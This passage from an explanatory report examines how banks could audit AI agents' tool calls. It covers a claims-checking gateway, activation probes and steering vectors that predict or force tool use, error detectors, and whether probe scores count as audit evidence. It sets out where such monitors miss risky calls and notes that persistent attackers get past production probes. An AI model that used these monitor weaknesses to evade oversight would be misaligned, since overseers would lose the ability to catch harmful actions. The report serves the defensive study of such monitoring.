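final decision = the most restrictive of (permission check, claims check, effect controls)

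A persuasive explanation therefore can't obtain anything that the other checks would refuse.

For data fields, the server applies this rule, where ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond":

fields in the call ⊆ fields the agent claims ⊆ fields the user's request allows

Suppose the loan officer's request allowed the agent to tell the broker only the application's status, but the agent's email also contains income and debts. If the agent claims that the email contains only the status, the server denies the call because it goes beyond the claim. If the agent accurately claims all three, the server denies the call because the claim goes beyond the request. But if the loan officer had also allowed the agent to share income and debts, all three claims would match both the request and the call. The server would at most hold the email for review, and the colleague would face the same decision as before.

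Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios that they wrote themselves, 96 of which contained a direct contradiction. They also connected it to software that could only create drafts, using 48 contradictory cases. The table shows how many contradictions got through with weaker and stronger checks:

| What the server requires | Allowed, of 96 | Passed on as drafts, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 | 48 |
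| All required fields filled in | 55 | 44 |
| Claims that match the tool and the content of the call | 35 | 28 |
| The full check | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the most useful result for a bank because it shows how little protection a "reason" box gives if nobody checks what the agent writes in it. The zeros in the bottom row are less impressive because Zhu and Wang defined the correct outcomes using the same rules that the program implements. The test therefore shows that the program follows its rules, but not how many bad calls those rules would catch in practice.

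Getting models to write usable claims was harder. Zhu and Wang asked four models to write them for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The outcome was as expected in 71 of 96 first attempts. After the models received feedback and tried again, the number fell to 66, so automatic correction made the results slightly worse. GPT-OSS and a Qwen model got every first attempt right, while a smaller Nvidia model got 7 of 24 right. Part of the shortfall came from outages at the service hosting the fourth model. None of the 64 attempts that should have ended in denial led to an allowed call, so the failures would mostly have wasted reviewers' time.

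In a test based on a public set of banking tasks, the full check denied all 12 attacks. The simpler versions held all 12 for human review because the tools were high-risk, so none of the attacks would have run immediately even without the full check. The full check could still help, because when the server denies a call, a human reviewer has no chance to approve it without checking it carefully.

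None of these experiments ran a real action, and Zhu and Wang didn't test what happens after a person approves a held call. They haven't released the code, and both are affiliated with the company that supported the research and maintains related software. Like the lender's gateway, the design assumes that no call bypasses it and that the facts it uses are correct.

For an audit, the stored result is more useful than free text because another program can repeat the comparison if the underlying facts are still available. But the system can't establish which inputs influenced the agent. The agent reports in one field whether untrusted text influenced it, and Zhu and Wang treat that entry as advisory because the server can't check it. A lender could use the same method to confirm that an applicant's debts were as high as the model claimed, but it would need a different test to find out whether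 those debts led the model to recommend rejection.

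## What a model's internal state reveals about a tool call

A bank that can't rely on its agent's written reasons can try to measure what happened inside the model. Researchers have looked for internal signs that a model needs a tool, that it is about to call one, that the call it just wrote is wrong, and that its next action is risky. The Barclays study by Tatsat and Shater, which uses probes to measure both the need for a tool and the risk of the action, is the most relevant to a bank.

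### How the Barclays monitor works

Tatsat and Shater use recorded agent runs from a dataset that Nvidia released for training models to use tools. They cut each run at every point where the agent chose its next step and keep only the text before that point, so the monitor's input never includes the step it has to predict.

1. **Label the step.** If the next step in the recorded run was a tool call, the label is "tool needed". Each tool call also gets a low, medium or high risk tier, based on keywords.
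2. **Record the activations.** The model processes the text, and a program saves its activations at six layers of GPT-OSS 20B or four layers of Gemma 3 27B. It averages them over the last 32 tokens, so each layer yields one long list of numbers, h.
3. **Convert them into features.** A sparse autoencoder for each layer computes z = φ(W·h + b). W and b are numbers it learned earlier, and φ is a function that leaves only a few features active. The program then joins the lists from all the layers.
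4. **Score the need for a tool.** The first probe computes p(tool needed) = σ(w·z + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 1.7 gives 0.85, and a total of −1.4 gives 0.20.
5. **Score the risk.** A second probe computes one total for each tier, s(low), s(medium) and s(high). The probability of high risk is e^s(high) divided by the sum of e^s over all three tiers.

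The first probe uses 200 features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma, and the second uses 1,000 for each.

In one of the recorded runs, a user asks about a series of companies. The tool-need score is 0.85 when the user asks for upcoming stock market listings and 0.88 when the user asks for Tesla's income statement. It falls to 0.20 at the next step, while the conversation is still about Tesla. These scores look sensible, but requests about the finances of Emerson and IBM in the same run score only 0.02 and 0.06. The published trace doesn't include the correct label for each step, so those two low scores could be errors, or the agent could already have had the data.

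### Accuracy on familiar data

On runs from the same dataset that weren't used in training, the tool-need probe was right at 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. This is clearly better than guessing, which would have scored around 50% because about half of the steps needed a tool. But for both models, the probe missed about a quarter of the steps that needed a tool. It also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that didn't need one for GPT-OSS and 32% for Gemma.

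The risk probe looks better at first, with 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. The full results are less impressive:

| Correct tier | GPT-OSS: rated low | Rated medium | Rated high | Gemma: rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 807 | 35 | 28 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 21 | 7 | 61 |

Most tool calls in the data are low-risk. A program that rated every call "low" would score 88.8% for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma, and the probe's accuracy is less than two percentage points higher. Unlike that program, the probe finds about 70% of the high-risk calls, but it rates about a quarter of all high-risk calls as low. A bank that skipped its checks on low-rated calls would miss those.

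### Transfer to a second benchmark

Tatsat and Shater also tested the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models use tools. The tool-need probe was correct on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The benchmark has a different mix of steps from the earlier test, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, though they are as high or higher. The published error rates imply that about 88% of the benchmark's steps need a tool. Always answering "tool needed" would therefore match the probe for GPT-OSS and beat it by about ten points for Gemma.

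The risk probe did much worse, matching the assigned tier at 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one trading example, it rated all five steps high-risk, including reading order details and looking up account information, but only the first step, placing the order, was labeled high-risk. Part of the problem is that the researchers had to fit the benchmark's tools into a risk scheme made for other tools. A bank would have the same difficulty and should expect to retrain and test the probes on its own agent's work.

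### What the features explain

Tatsat and Shater also trained plain probes on the raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder. These predicted better on the held-out data:

| Accuracy on held-out data | GPT-OSS, features | GPT-OSS, raw activations | Gemma, features | Gemma, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk tier | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

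On the second benchmark, neither kind of probe was consistently better. The researchers acknowledge all this but consider the feature-based probe more useful to an auditor because it shows which features contributed to the score, while a raw probe gives only the score.

The value of this evidence depends on whether the features mean anything to the auditor. The five strongest tool-need features for GPT-OSS are labeled "mathematical expressions, numbers", "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language", "numerical values, sequences" and "coordinates, measurements". One of Gemma's is labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation". Suppose the bank's monitor had held the email to the broker and listed "numbers and numerical data" as the main reason. Nearly every email about a mortgage contains numbers, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about why the monitor held this one.

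Gemma's strongest risk features concern usernames, passwords and logging in, which makes sense because the high-risk tier includes authentication tools. But one of the strongest for GPT-OSS is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which has no obvious connection to the risk of a tool call.

A language model wrote the labels after reading a summary of the text that activates each feature most strongly. Tatsat and Shater treat these labels only as aids to interpretation. The developer of Kiji Inspector, an open-source toolkit from the software company Dataiku, also warns against treating such labels as ground truth. According to QCon AI's conference page *Opening the Black Box*, the toolkit records activations at the moment the model commits to a tool, trains sparse autoencoders on them, and compares pairs of requests that differ slightly, such as "look this up internally" and "search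 the web". The comparison is meant to separate the features that matter for the choice from those that happen to be active.

Kiji Inspector has processed more than 500,000 such pairs, from areas including investment analysis and customer support. It also tests whether each label identifies the words that activate the feature. A bank should ask for a test like this before it shows feature labels to an auditor. But QCon AI overstates the test by presenting it as proof that the explanations find the correct causal mechanism, because a label can describe a feature perfectly even if the feature had no effect on which tool the model chose. The page gives no accuracy figures, so the toolkit can't be compared with the Barclays monitor.

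### Risk tiers from keywords

A more basic problem is that the researchers assigned the risk labels by keyword. Of the 968 tools, 920 are in the low tier, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. Tools that send email are in the high tier, and tools that only read data are in the low tier.

Under this scheme, the email to the broker and an email confirming an appointment are both high-risk. The look-up of the customer's income is low-risk, even though it supplied the information the bank should not have disclosed. So even a perfect risk probe would not distinguish the harmful email from the harmless one.

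The bank's gateway could apply the same scheme without a probe. It receives the tool's name before the tool runs, so it can look up the correct tier in a list every time. The probe's only advantage here is a slightly earlier warning, before the model has written the call. The probe could be much more useful if it were trained on labels that reflect the harm in each case, for example from a bank's reviews of past emails. That would take a lot of work, and nobody knows yet whether it would succeed.

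### Does the signal influence the decision?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, explains that a probe's high accuracy shows only that a property can be read from the model's activations, not that the property affects the model's behaviour.

Tatsat and Shater tested how much their probe depends on its strongest features by setting them to zero and running the probe again. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the probe's answer at four of ten steps, and removing twenty also changed four. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed the answer at only one of ten steps. Ten steps per model are far too few for a reliable estimate. More importantly, the researchers changed only the probe's inputs, not the language model's computation. The test therefore shows which features the probe depends on but, as they point out, not whether those features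 influence the model's choice.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed the model's activations. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model, Qwen3-8B, called a tool when asked to *write* a function but answered in text when asked to *discuss* the same function. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, using 300 to find the signal and holding back 200 to test it.

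They first copied activations from the "write" version into the "discuss" version, one layer and position at a time. At layer 24, replacing the activations at the last position of the prompt was enough to produce a tool call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference over the 300 pairs:

μ = average of [h(write) − h(discuss)]

Here h is the list of activations at that layer and position. The researchers call μ the tool-call vector. Adding it during the "discuss" requests raised the share that led to a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it during the "write" requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%.

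The vector also worked for web searches, database queries and sending email, after the researchers adjusted its length for each. This is much better evidence of a causal role than the Barclays test. But the effect was weaker in long conversations with 16 to 43 tools, which are closer to a bank's use. Adding the vector produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would have answered in text, while subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of the calls. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, but the vector doesn't fully control the decision in these conversations.

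Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models, though the one in IBM's Granite had much less effect outside the original coding requests. They studied only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it picks or whether the arguments are right. Their main experiments used a mode in which Qwen3-8B doesn't write out reasoning first.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes experiments in which Wu and colleagues made a model switch from one tool to another by adding the average difference between its activations for the two tools. The model then wrote arguments that fitted the new tool. The experiments covered only single requests and swaps between two chosen tools, so they don't show how well the method works in a long agent run.

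For an auditor, the most practical finding of Gong and colleagues may be that changing the prompt's template can change how often an agent acts. With the complete standard prompt, a neutral request had an 85% chance of leading to a tool call. Without the part that shows the model how to format a call, the chance was practically zero. With only that part, it was close to 100%, even for requests to discuss something. The bank should therefore record the template and its version with every run.

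### Calls the agent should have made

A log contains only the calls an agent made, so if the agent answered from memory when it should have looked something up, the log has no entry for the missing step. Tatsat and Shater consider detecting such omissions the most useful application of their tool-need probe.

In a replay of 760 recorded runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these missed calls, close to the 74% of all needed calls that it recognised in the earlier test. The probe therefore does more than predict the model's next action, because a probe that did only that would have missed most of the skipped calls.

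The feature-based probe may simply detect the kind of request that usually needs a tool. A program that reads only the text of the conversation might do this equally well, and a bank could use one even with a rented model. The study compares the probe with a raw probe, but not with a text-only program.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) interpret similar results as evidence that models often recognise that they need a tool but don't use one. They gave four small models arithmetic problems and factual questions, ten times each, without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool. The models' tool use didn't match this need in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to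 41.8% of the factual questions.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both often worked fairly well, especially on arithmetic. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the two directions were almost unrelated in the late layers just before the model starts to write. In the models they traced in detail, the first probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary in most of the mismatches between need and action.

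Saying that the model "knew" is an exaggeration. The researchers trained the first probe to identify correctly whether a tool was needed, so it is unsurprising that most of the remaining errors appear to come from the model's action. In arithmetic, the probe could also be detecting how long or complicated a problem is. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such visible difficulty makes the signal easier to find, and their probes did worse on the factual questions.

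The readings were still useful. When the researchers used the first probe to force or prevent a tool call on new questions, the mismatch for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found a strong signal in six models, where 89% to 96% of the time its probes gave a higher score to a task that needed a tool than to one that didn't.

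These studies define a "needed" tool differently. For Tatsat and Shater, it is the tool that the recorded run used next. In the other two studies, a tool is needed if the model gets the answer wrong without it. A bank is more concerned with whether its policy requires the step. For example, a model might know a customer's address from earlier in the conversation and still have to check it again before sending a letter.

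### A probe or a workflow rule

Suppose the bank keeps a register of brokers and the customers they currently represent, and the agent should have checked it before emailing the broker but didn't. The Barclays probe would probably not have caught this, because it estimates whether the agent needs *some* tool. The probe would have indicated that a tool was needed, and the monitor would have counted the step as correct because the agent called the email tool.

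A simple workflow rule would have caught it by blocking any email containing customer data unless the agent had checked the recipient against the register that day. An auditor can apply the same rule later by looking for the check in the case's records.

| | Tool-need probe | Workflow rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | A likely need for some tool | The absence of a particular step |
| Errors | Missed about a quarter of needed calls in the Barclays test | None for the step it checks, if the records are correct |
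| Needs the model's activations | Yes | No |
| Steps nobody anticipated | Could flag some of them | Can't detect them |
| After a change of model | Needs new training and tests | Stays the same |

The last advantage of the probe is that it might flag a step nobody anticipated. For example, a loan officer could ask the agent about something for which the bank has no rule, and the agent might answer with an outdated interest rate instead of looking up the current one. A probe could flag that answer for review. The number of false warnings the bank would also get depends on how often the agent skips such a step.

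For a step that the bank already requires, a rule is much better than a probe. To train a probe on its policy, the bank would have to label past cases by whether the step was necessary. If its staff can explain how they choose the labels, they can usually write the rule directly. A probe makes more sense if experienced employees agree on the labels but can't put their reasons into a rule.

### Calls with the wrong tool or arguments

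Other probes check a call for mistakes after the model writes it but before the software runs it. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested this in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, using calculators and similar tools for finance, health and shopping. They took activations from the model's last layer at the tool's name, the arguments and the end of the call. A small classifier then estimated whether the call was wrong, meaning that its tool or arguments differed from those in a reference answer.

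The classifier was most accurate with GPT-OSS 20B, at 86%, but it caught only 53% of that model's wrong calls. The paper's comparison with other methods gives 86% instead of 53%, because it averages over correct and wrong calls. With a Qwen model, accuracy was 74%, although rating every call as correct would have scored 83%. The detailed results seem to cover all the collected calls, including those used for training, so performance on new calls could be worse.

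A simpler method did better in most respects. The researchers gave each model the same request three times and checked whether the calls agreed. For GPT-OSS, this caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms and was 95% accurate overall. The probe caught a larger share of wrong calls only with the Qwen model. Healy and colleagues prefer their probe because it doesn't require extra runs, which matters for a service that has to respond immediately. A bank usually has time for two more runs before it sends an email to an outsider. It can also use this method with a rented model, because repeating a request doesn't require access to the activations.

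*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar result for false statements in general. In all but the smallest models it tested, the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities of the words in its output, detected errors about as well as a probe or better. The paper recommends using both and describes probes as especially useful when a warning has to come before the model writes anything.

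*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers, from an American national laboratory and the National Security Agency, ran 18 models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark. They dropped the least reliable models and trained a probe on every fifth layer of the rest. Most probes scored a randomly chosen wrong call higher than a correct one more than 80% of the time. The probes worked better on the largest models, and best in the middle and late layers. The last layer, which the Amazon researchers used, may therefore not be the best choice.

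These probes also covered a kind of error that is easy to miss in a log. If the agent emails the wrong broker at a valid address, the log contains the address, but nothing marks it as a mistake. Software can find a missing argument or a word where a number should be, but it can't recognise a wrong value without knowing the right one. In the benchmark, about 3% to 9% of all calls by the more reliable models contained wrong values of this kind.

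The probes could also detect kinds of error that were missing from their training data, though less reliably. This is encouraging because a bank can't list every mistake in advance. However, the probes raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, they flagged about 34% of correct calls by the largest models and 50% to 60% of those by the smaller ones. Yeats and colleagues used short, clearly defined tasks and note that real work with longer conversations may be different.

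The email to the actual broker would probably have passed this check too, because the address was correct and activations can't reveal a fact the agent never received.

### Activation monitors in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its research informed the activation probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They don't assess whether Gemini has chosen the right tool, so they are evidence that the technology works at scale but not that it works for tool calls.

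The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model reading the same requests, with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation. Combining the two did even better, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing about 8% to the language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested probes for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small language model used as a monitor needs about 8 billion.

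Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, so they had to design new kinds. An agent that has read a customer file and several emails is working with a long text, and a bank shouldn't assume that a probe tested on single requests will still work for such an agent. The new designs also did little against attackers who kept changing their requests until one got through.

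A probe that protects Google against misuse doesn't necessarily give customers a score they can store. It is unclear which other developers run such monitors, or whether any share the results with customers. "Production-grade" in the full title of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes quality and doesn't establish that the system is in use. A bank should ask its vendor whether probes run on its agent's traffic, what they detect, whether the bank can receive the scores, and how long the vendor keeps them.

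A bank that runs an open model itself can take its own readings, though it may need extra software. Yeats and colleagues ran their models with a program that gave access only to the last layer, so they fed the finished text through a second program to obtain the others. A bank could do the same months later for a disputed email if it had kept the exact text and the same version of the model. It wouldn't need to have stored activations for every call, but the reading would come too late to stop the email.

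## Whether internal readings count as audit evidence

A bank that runs its own model can produce an activation reading for a disputed email months later, but an auditor still has to decide whether to rely on it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, sets out a general test in *AS 1105*, which requires evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and the amount needed rises with the risk. To be appropriate, it must be relevant to the claim being tested and reliable, so that the auditor has good grounds to believe it. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so a bank can't fix a doubtful probe score by adding ten thousand others like it.

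### How the standard treats different records

The PCAOB wrote the standard for audits of financial statements and of the controls behind them. It could apply directly to an agent that posts payments to a ledger, but it applies to the broker's email only by analogy. The comparison is still useful:

| Evidence about the agent | Closest case in the standard | What follows for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
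| Approval in the gateway's log | Inspecting records for authorisation | Good evidence if the controls over the log work |
| The broker's copy of the email, sent directly to the auditor | Information from an independent source | Generally more reliable than the bank's own copy |
| The model's explanation | Asking the company's staff | Not enough alone to show that a control works |
| Probe score that the bank computes | Information the company produces | Test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both |
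| Probe score that a vendor sends to the bank | Outside information the company passes on electronically | Understand its source, and test whether the bank changed it or test the controls over it |

The rule behind the last row applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from WICPA, an American accountants' association.

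Many other countries use ISA 500, the equivalent standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is now revising it. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would change the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements for judging its relevance and reliability. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standard is unlikely to settle whether probe scores count as audit evidence. The board is accepting comments until 15 December 2026 (*Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*) and has scheduled the final text for the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

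### The case in seven premises

Suppose the bank offers a probe score as evidence about the email to the broker. An auditor could rely on it if all of the following were true:

1. The reading concerns this action.
2. It measures what its label says.
3. The bank knows the error rate for its own agent.
4. An independent party can reproduce the reading.
5. The bank can obtain it.
6. The bank stores it as securely as its other logs.
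7. A reviewer can understand it.

A reading that fails on one of these points may still have some value, but the auditor can conclude less from it.

### The reading and the call

The Barclays monitor reads the model's activations before the model writes its next step. Agents usually run with some randomness, so from the same conversation the model might send the email in one run and ask the loan officer a question in another. Both runs would get the same score, because the monitor reads activations only from the conversation they share. The score is therefore evidence about the situation the agent faced, and provides little evidence about the email itself.

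Tatsat and Shater's testing method makes this worse, because they tested their probes against the next step in Nvidia's recorded run, where GPT-OSS or Gemma might have acted differently. A probe's score can therefore match the recorded step even when the agent would have done something else.

A bank can mostly solve this problem by taking a second reading after the model has written the call and before the software runs it. The probes that look for wrong arguments already work at that point. If the gateway stores both readings under the call's identifier, an auditor can at least be sure which email they belong to.

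### What "high risk" means

The monitor assigns risk tiers based on keywords in tool names, sometimes with odd results. It puts a tool called "run-code" in the medium tier and one called "python_exec" in the high tier, although both names suggest a tool that runs code.

Tatsat and Shater argue that the probe detects more than tool names, because its strongest features concern passwords, accounts and logging in. They may be right, but they trained and scored the probe against the keyword tiers, so its accuracy shows only how well its output matches those tiers. The score has very little relevance to a claim such as "the recipient was entitled to this information".

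The total number of alarms can be correct even when some of the alarms are wrong. Tatsat and Shater define a high-risk call at run time as one that the probe places in the high tier. In the GPT-OSS test data, the probe placed 69 calls in that tier, and 69 calls belonged there, but only 49 calls were in both groups. A bank that reported the total to its examiners would have given the right number, but 20 of the calls it counted would have been flagged wrongly.

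This premise is false for the Barclays risk score, but it could become true for a probe that the bank trained on labels reflecting actual harm and tested on emails the probe hadn't seen. Changing the activations, as in the tool-call vector experiments, could then show whether the signal affects the agent's choice.

### How many alarms would be right

The published error rates come from Nvidia's recordings. The GPT-OSS risk probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls (71%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 918 other calls (2.2%). High-risk calls made up 7% of that test, and 71% of the calls the probe flagged were high-risk.

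They could easily be much rarer at a bank. Assume that one call in 1,000 is high-risk, that the agent makes 100,000 calls, and that the probe's error rates stay the same:

true alarms = 100 × 49/69 ≈ 71

false alarms = 99,900 × 20/918 ≈ 2,180

share of alarms that are right = 71/(71 + 2,180) ≈ 3%

At ten minutes per alarm, analysts would spend about 375 hours on them, and 29 high-risk calls would still have raised no alarm. The result depends heavily on how common such calls are:

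| High-risk calls | True alarms per 100,000 calls | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100, as in the test | 4,970 | 2,030 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 710 | 2,160 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71 | 2,180 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 2,180 | 0.3% |

Any detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when bad calls are rare. The gateway that Nian and colleagues describe wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. If one call in 1,000 were bad, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every bad call.

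But these tiers follow from the tools' names, so a gateway with a list of those names would find all 100 high-risk calls with no false alarms. The probe would be worth the reviewers' time only if it detected something the list can't, such as an email that is wrong for its recipient.

A more accurate probe would still raise mostly false alarms if high-risk calls were rare. Tatsat and Shater's probe on raw activations, tested on a slightly different set of calls, caught 64 of 83 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 8 of 881 others. If one call in 1,000 were high-risk, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The probe also has no features to show the auditor.

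For half of its alarms to be correct, the feature-based probe could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,400 harmless calls. The test included only 918 harmless calls, far too few to establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms among them, the bank could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 300. To establish the lower rate with the same confidence, it would need around 4,200 harmless calls without a false alarm.

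The bank can't treat the score as a probability either. In the trading example from the second benchmark, the probe scored placing an order as 98.4% likely to be high risk and creating a support ticket as 98.3% likely, although the researchers' own scheme classified creating the ticket as medium risk.

The best reply is that a bank can measure the error rates on its own agent. False alarms are easy to count because analysts look at every alarm anyway. Misses take much more work to find. In the example, 29 high-risk calls are among the nearly 98,000 that raised no alarm, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,400 calls, on average, to find one. Planting bad calls in a test system takes less work, but it shows only how the probe handles the kinds of mistakes that staff thought of.

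The bank could also limit the probe to cases where harm is more common. Suppose that, after the agent has opened a customer's file, one in 100 of its emails to outsiders is wrong. If a probe trained to recognise those wrong emails had the same error rates as above, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct, which could be a reasonable workload. No published result shows that such a probe would work, so these error rates are an assumption.

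### Repeating the reading

A reading is easier to reproduce than the agent's run, which may differ each time. A reading of stored text involves no random choice, so the same text in the same model should give almost the same activations.

Small differences remain because computers round their results, and a server that groups requests differently may add the numbers in a different order and so round differently. These differences should matter mainly when a score is close to the alarm threshold. A bank could decide in advance to treat scores within a small margin of the threshold as undecided.

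The auditor also needs the exact text with its template, the model's weights and number format, the autoencoder, the list of layers, the probe's weights and the threshold. With these, the auditor can do two things that the PCAOB distinguishes.

If the bank stores the 1,000 feature values that the risk probe uses, the auditor can check the arithmetic by multiplying them by the probe's weights and recalculating the score. At four bytes per value, storing them for 100,000 calls takes about 0.4 gigabytes. The Barclays study shows why this check is worthwhile. Its main results list a score of 0.64 for the GPT-OSS risk probe on a measure that weights the three tiers equally, but the published counts yield 0.70, which is the figure in the study's appendix.

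Reperformance goes further because the auditor runs the stored text through the model again and obtains new activations. Only reperformance can show that the stored feature values came from that text and that model.

The explanation attached to a score is harder to reproduce than the score. Tatsat and Shater warn that features may change with the model's checkpoint (a saved version of its weights) and with the autoencoder's training. They expect the signal's general location, in the model's late layers, to be more stable. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) also acknowledge that features aren't consistent across training runs. They cite Méloux and colleagues, who question whether a model's behaviour has a single correct explanation at this level.

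Suppose the bank's autoencoder attributes an alarm to "passwords" and a consultant's new one attributes it to "formal language". Both might predict the risk equally well, and the auditor would have no obvious way to choose between them. The bank can reproduce its explanation by keeping the old autoencoder, but that only proves the tool is consistent with itself.

### Models the bank doesn't control

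All of this assumes that the bank can access the model's activations, which it usually can't if it rents the model. There are three possible substitutes for the activations.

The vendor could compute the score and send it to the bank, but the auditor would then have to understand how the vendor produced it. If the vendor won't reveal what the probe detects, or disclaims its accuracy, the auditor should count that against the score, because the PCAOB tells auditors to consider such restrictions when they judge reliability.

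An outside accountant could examine the vendor's probe on behalf of all customers, much as in a SOC 2 report, so the vendor would not have to give each bank access to the model. Because the report would describe how the probe worked over a period, the bank would still need a record of the score for the disputed email.

The bank could also run the agent's conversation through an open model and read that model's activations. This might predict bad calls quite well. But the activations would come from a different model, so the bank shouldn't record them in the file as the agent's internal state. The bank would in effect have built a text classifier, which may be adequate for finding emails to review.

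If the vendor replaces the model without telling the bank, the probe's old error rates may no longer apply. The contract should require a fixed version and notice of any change. If the bank receives the probe's scores, it can also submit the same test conversations every day and compare the results. A sudden shift would show that something had changed, although it could be the probe rather than the model.

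### Storing and explaining the score

Secure storage is the easiest premise to satisfy. A score is small, and the gateway can add it to the same hash chain as the approval, along with the versions of the model and probe. The bank must also keep scores for calls that raised no alarm. Without them, the auditor can't check whether the record is complete or estimate how often the probe missed something. The feature list may reveal what a customer's email was about, so it needs the same access limits as the email itself.

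Understanding an alarm is harder, because many feature labels don't explain it. For GPT-OSS, two features concerning formal language and measurements are among the five strongest for both tool need and risk. Their published labels also differ slightly between the two probes. Tatsat and Shater report no test in which auditors used the features.

Sengupta and colleagues warn that "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. A list of plausible features could easily have this effect, because readers tend to supply the missing connection themselves.

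Auditors don't have to understand every number themselves, because they can rely on specialists. When a company has used its own specialist, the PCAOB requires auditors to examine the data, assumptions and methods that specialist used. Those requirements exclude specialists in information technology, which may well include people who build probes, but the same checks would still be sensible. Most reviewers would find one tested sentence, such as "Of the last 200 alarms like this one, 6 were justified," more useful than a list of features.

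### Action or internal state?

Sengupta and colleagues make the most ambitious case for internal evidence. They argue that audits, certification, insurance and procurement need causal evidence about how a model works, and that tests of its behaviour can't supply it. They therefore want developers to build models that people can inspect, with separable parts and permanent records that link outputs to the computations behind them. In one of their examples, an auditor checks that the parts of a model that detect bias become active for every demographic group.

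Sengupta and colleagues' position paper contains no experiments. They acknowledge that the methods need expert labour and don't yet scale to the largest models, and that the tools and institutions for real audits don't exist at scale. As a next step they propose pilot audits of medium-sized open models, which is a sensible research plan but not something a bank can base this year's audit on.

Tatsat and Shater claim less, presenting their monitor as an addition to logs and outside tests, for use at important decision points. The aim is practical, but the monitor's value for audit still depends on how much its features explain.

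Nian and colleagues take the opposite view and treat the action as the thing under audit. They write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν the verdict on compliance, r the responsible component or chain, and σ the protection of the record. None of the five entries is an internal state. They add that many failures come from tools, approvals, updates and combinations of agents, so that even a perfectly aligned model would be impossible to audit inside a badly recorded system.

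They are right for most questions about the broker's email, because the approval, the text, the recipient and the missing check of the broker's status are all facts outside the model.

The entry for responsibility leaves some room for internal evidence. If an agent makes an unexpected payment, the cause could be the model, the prompt template or a document the agent read, and different people may be responsible for each. Reruns will often distinguish these causes, but experiments on activations can sometimes locate the cause more precisely. Nian and colleagues also admit they have no formal proof that their five entries are complete. The action should remain the unit of audit, with internal readings as one possible way to explain it.

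### Five uses, graded

The grades below are for readings like those in the published studies.

| Use | Grade | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a review | Good | Few enough alarms for staff to examine |
| Investigating an incident | Fair | The exact text and model still exist |
| Supporting other evidence | Limited | Error rates from the bank's own agent |
| Testing a control | Good for the monitor itself, poor for other controls | A score for every call |
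| Proving compliance | Unsuitable | None would be enough under ordinary rules |

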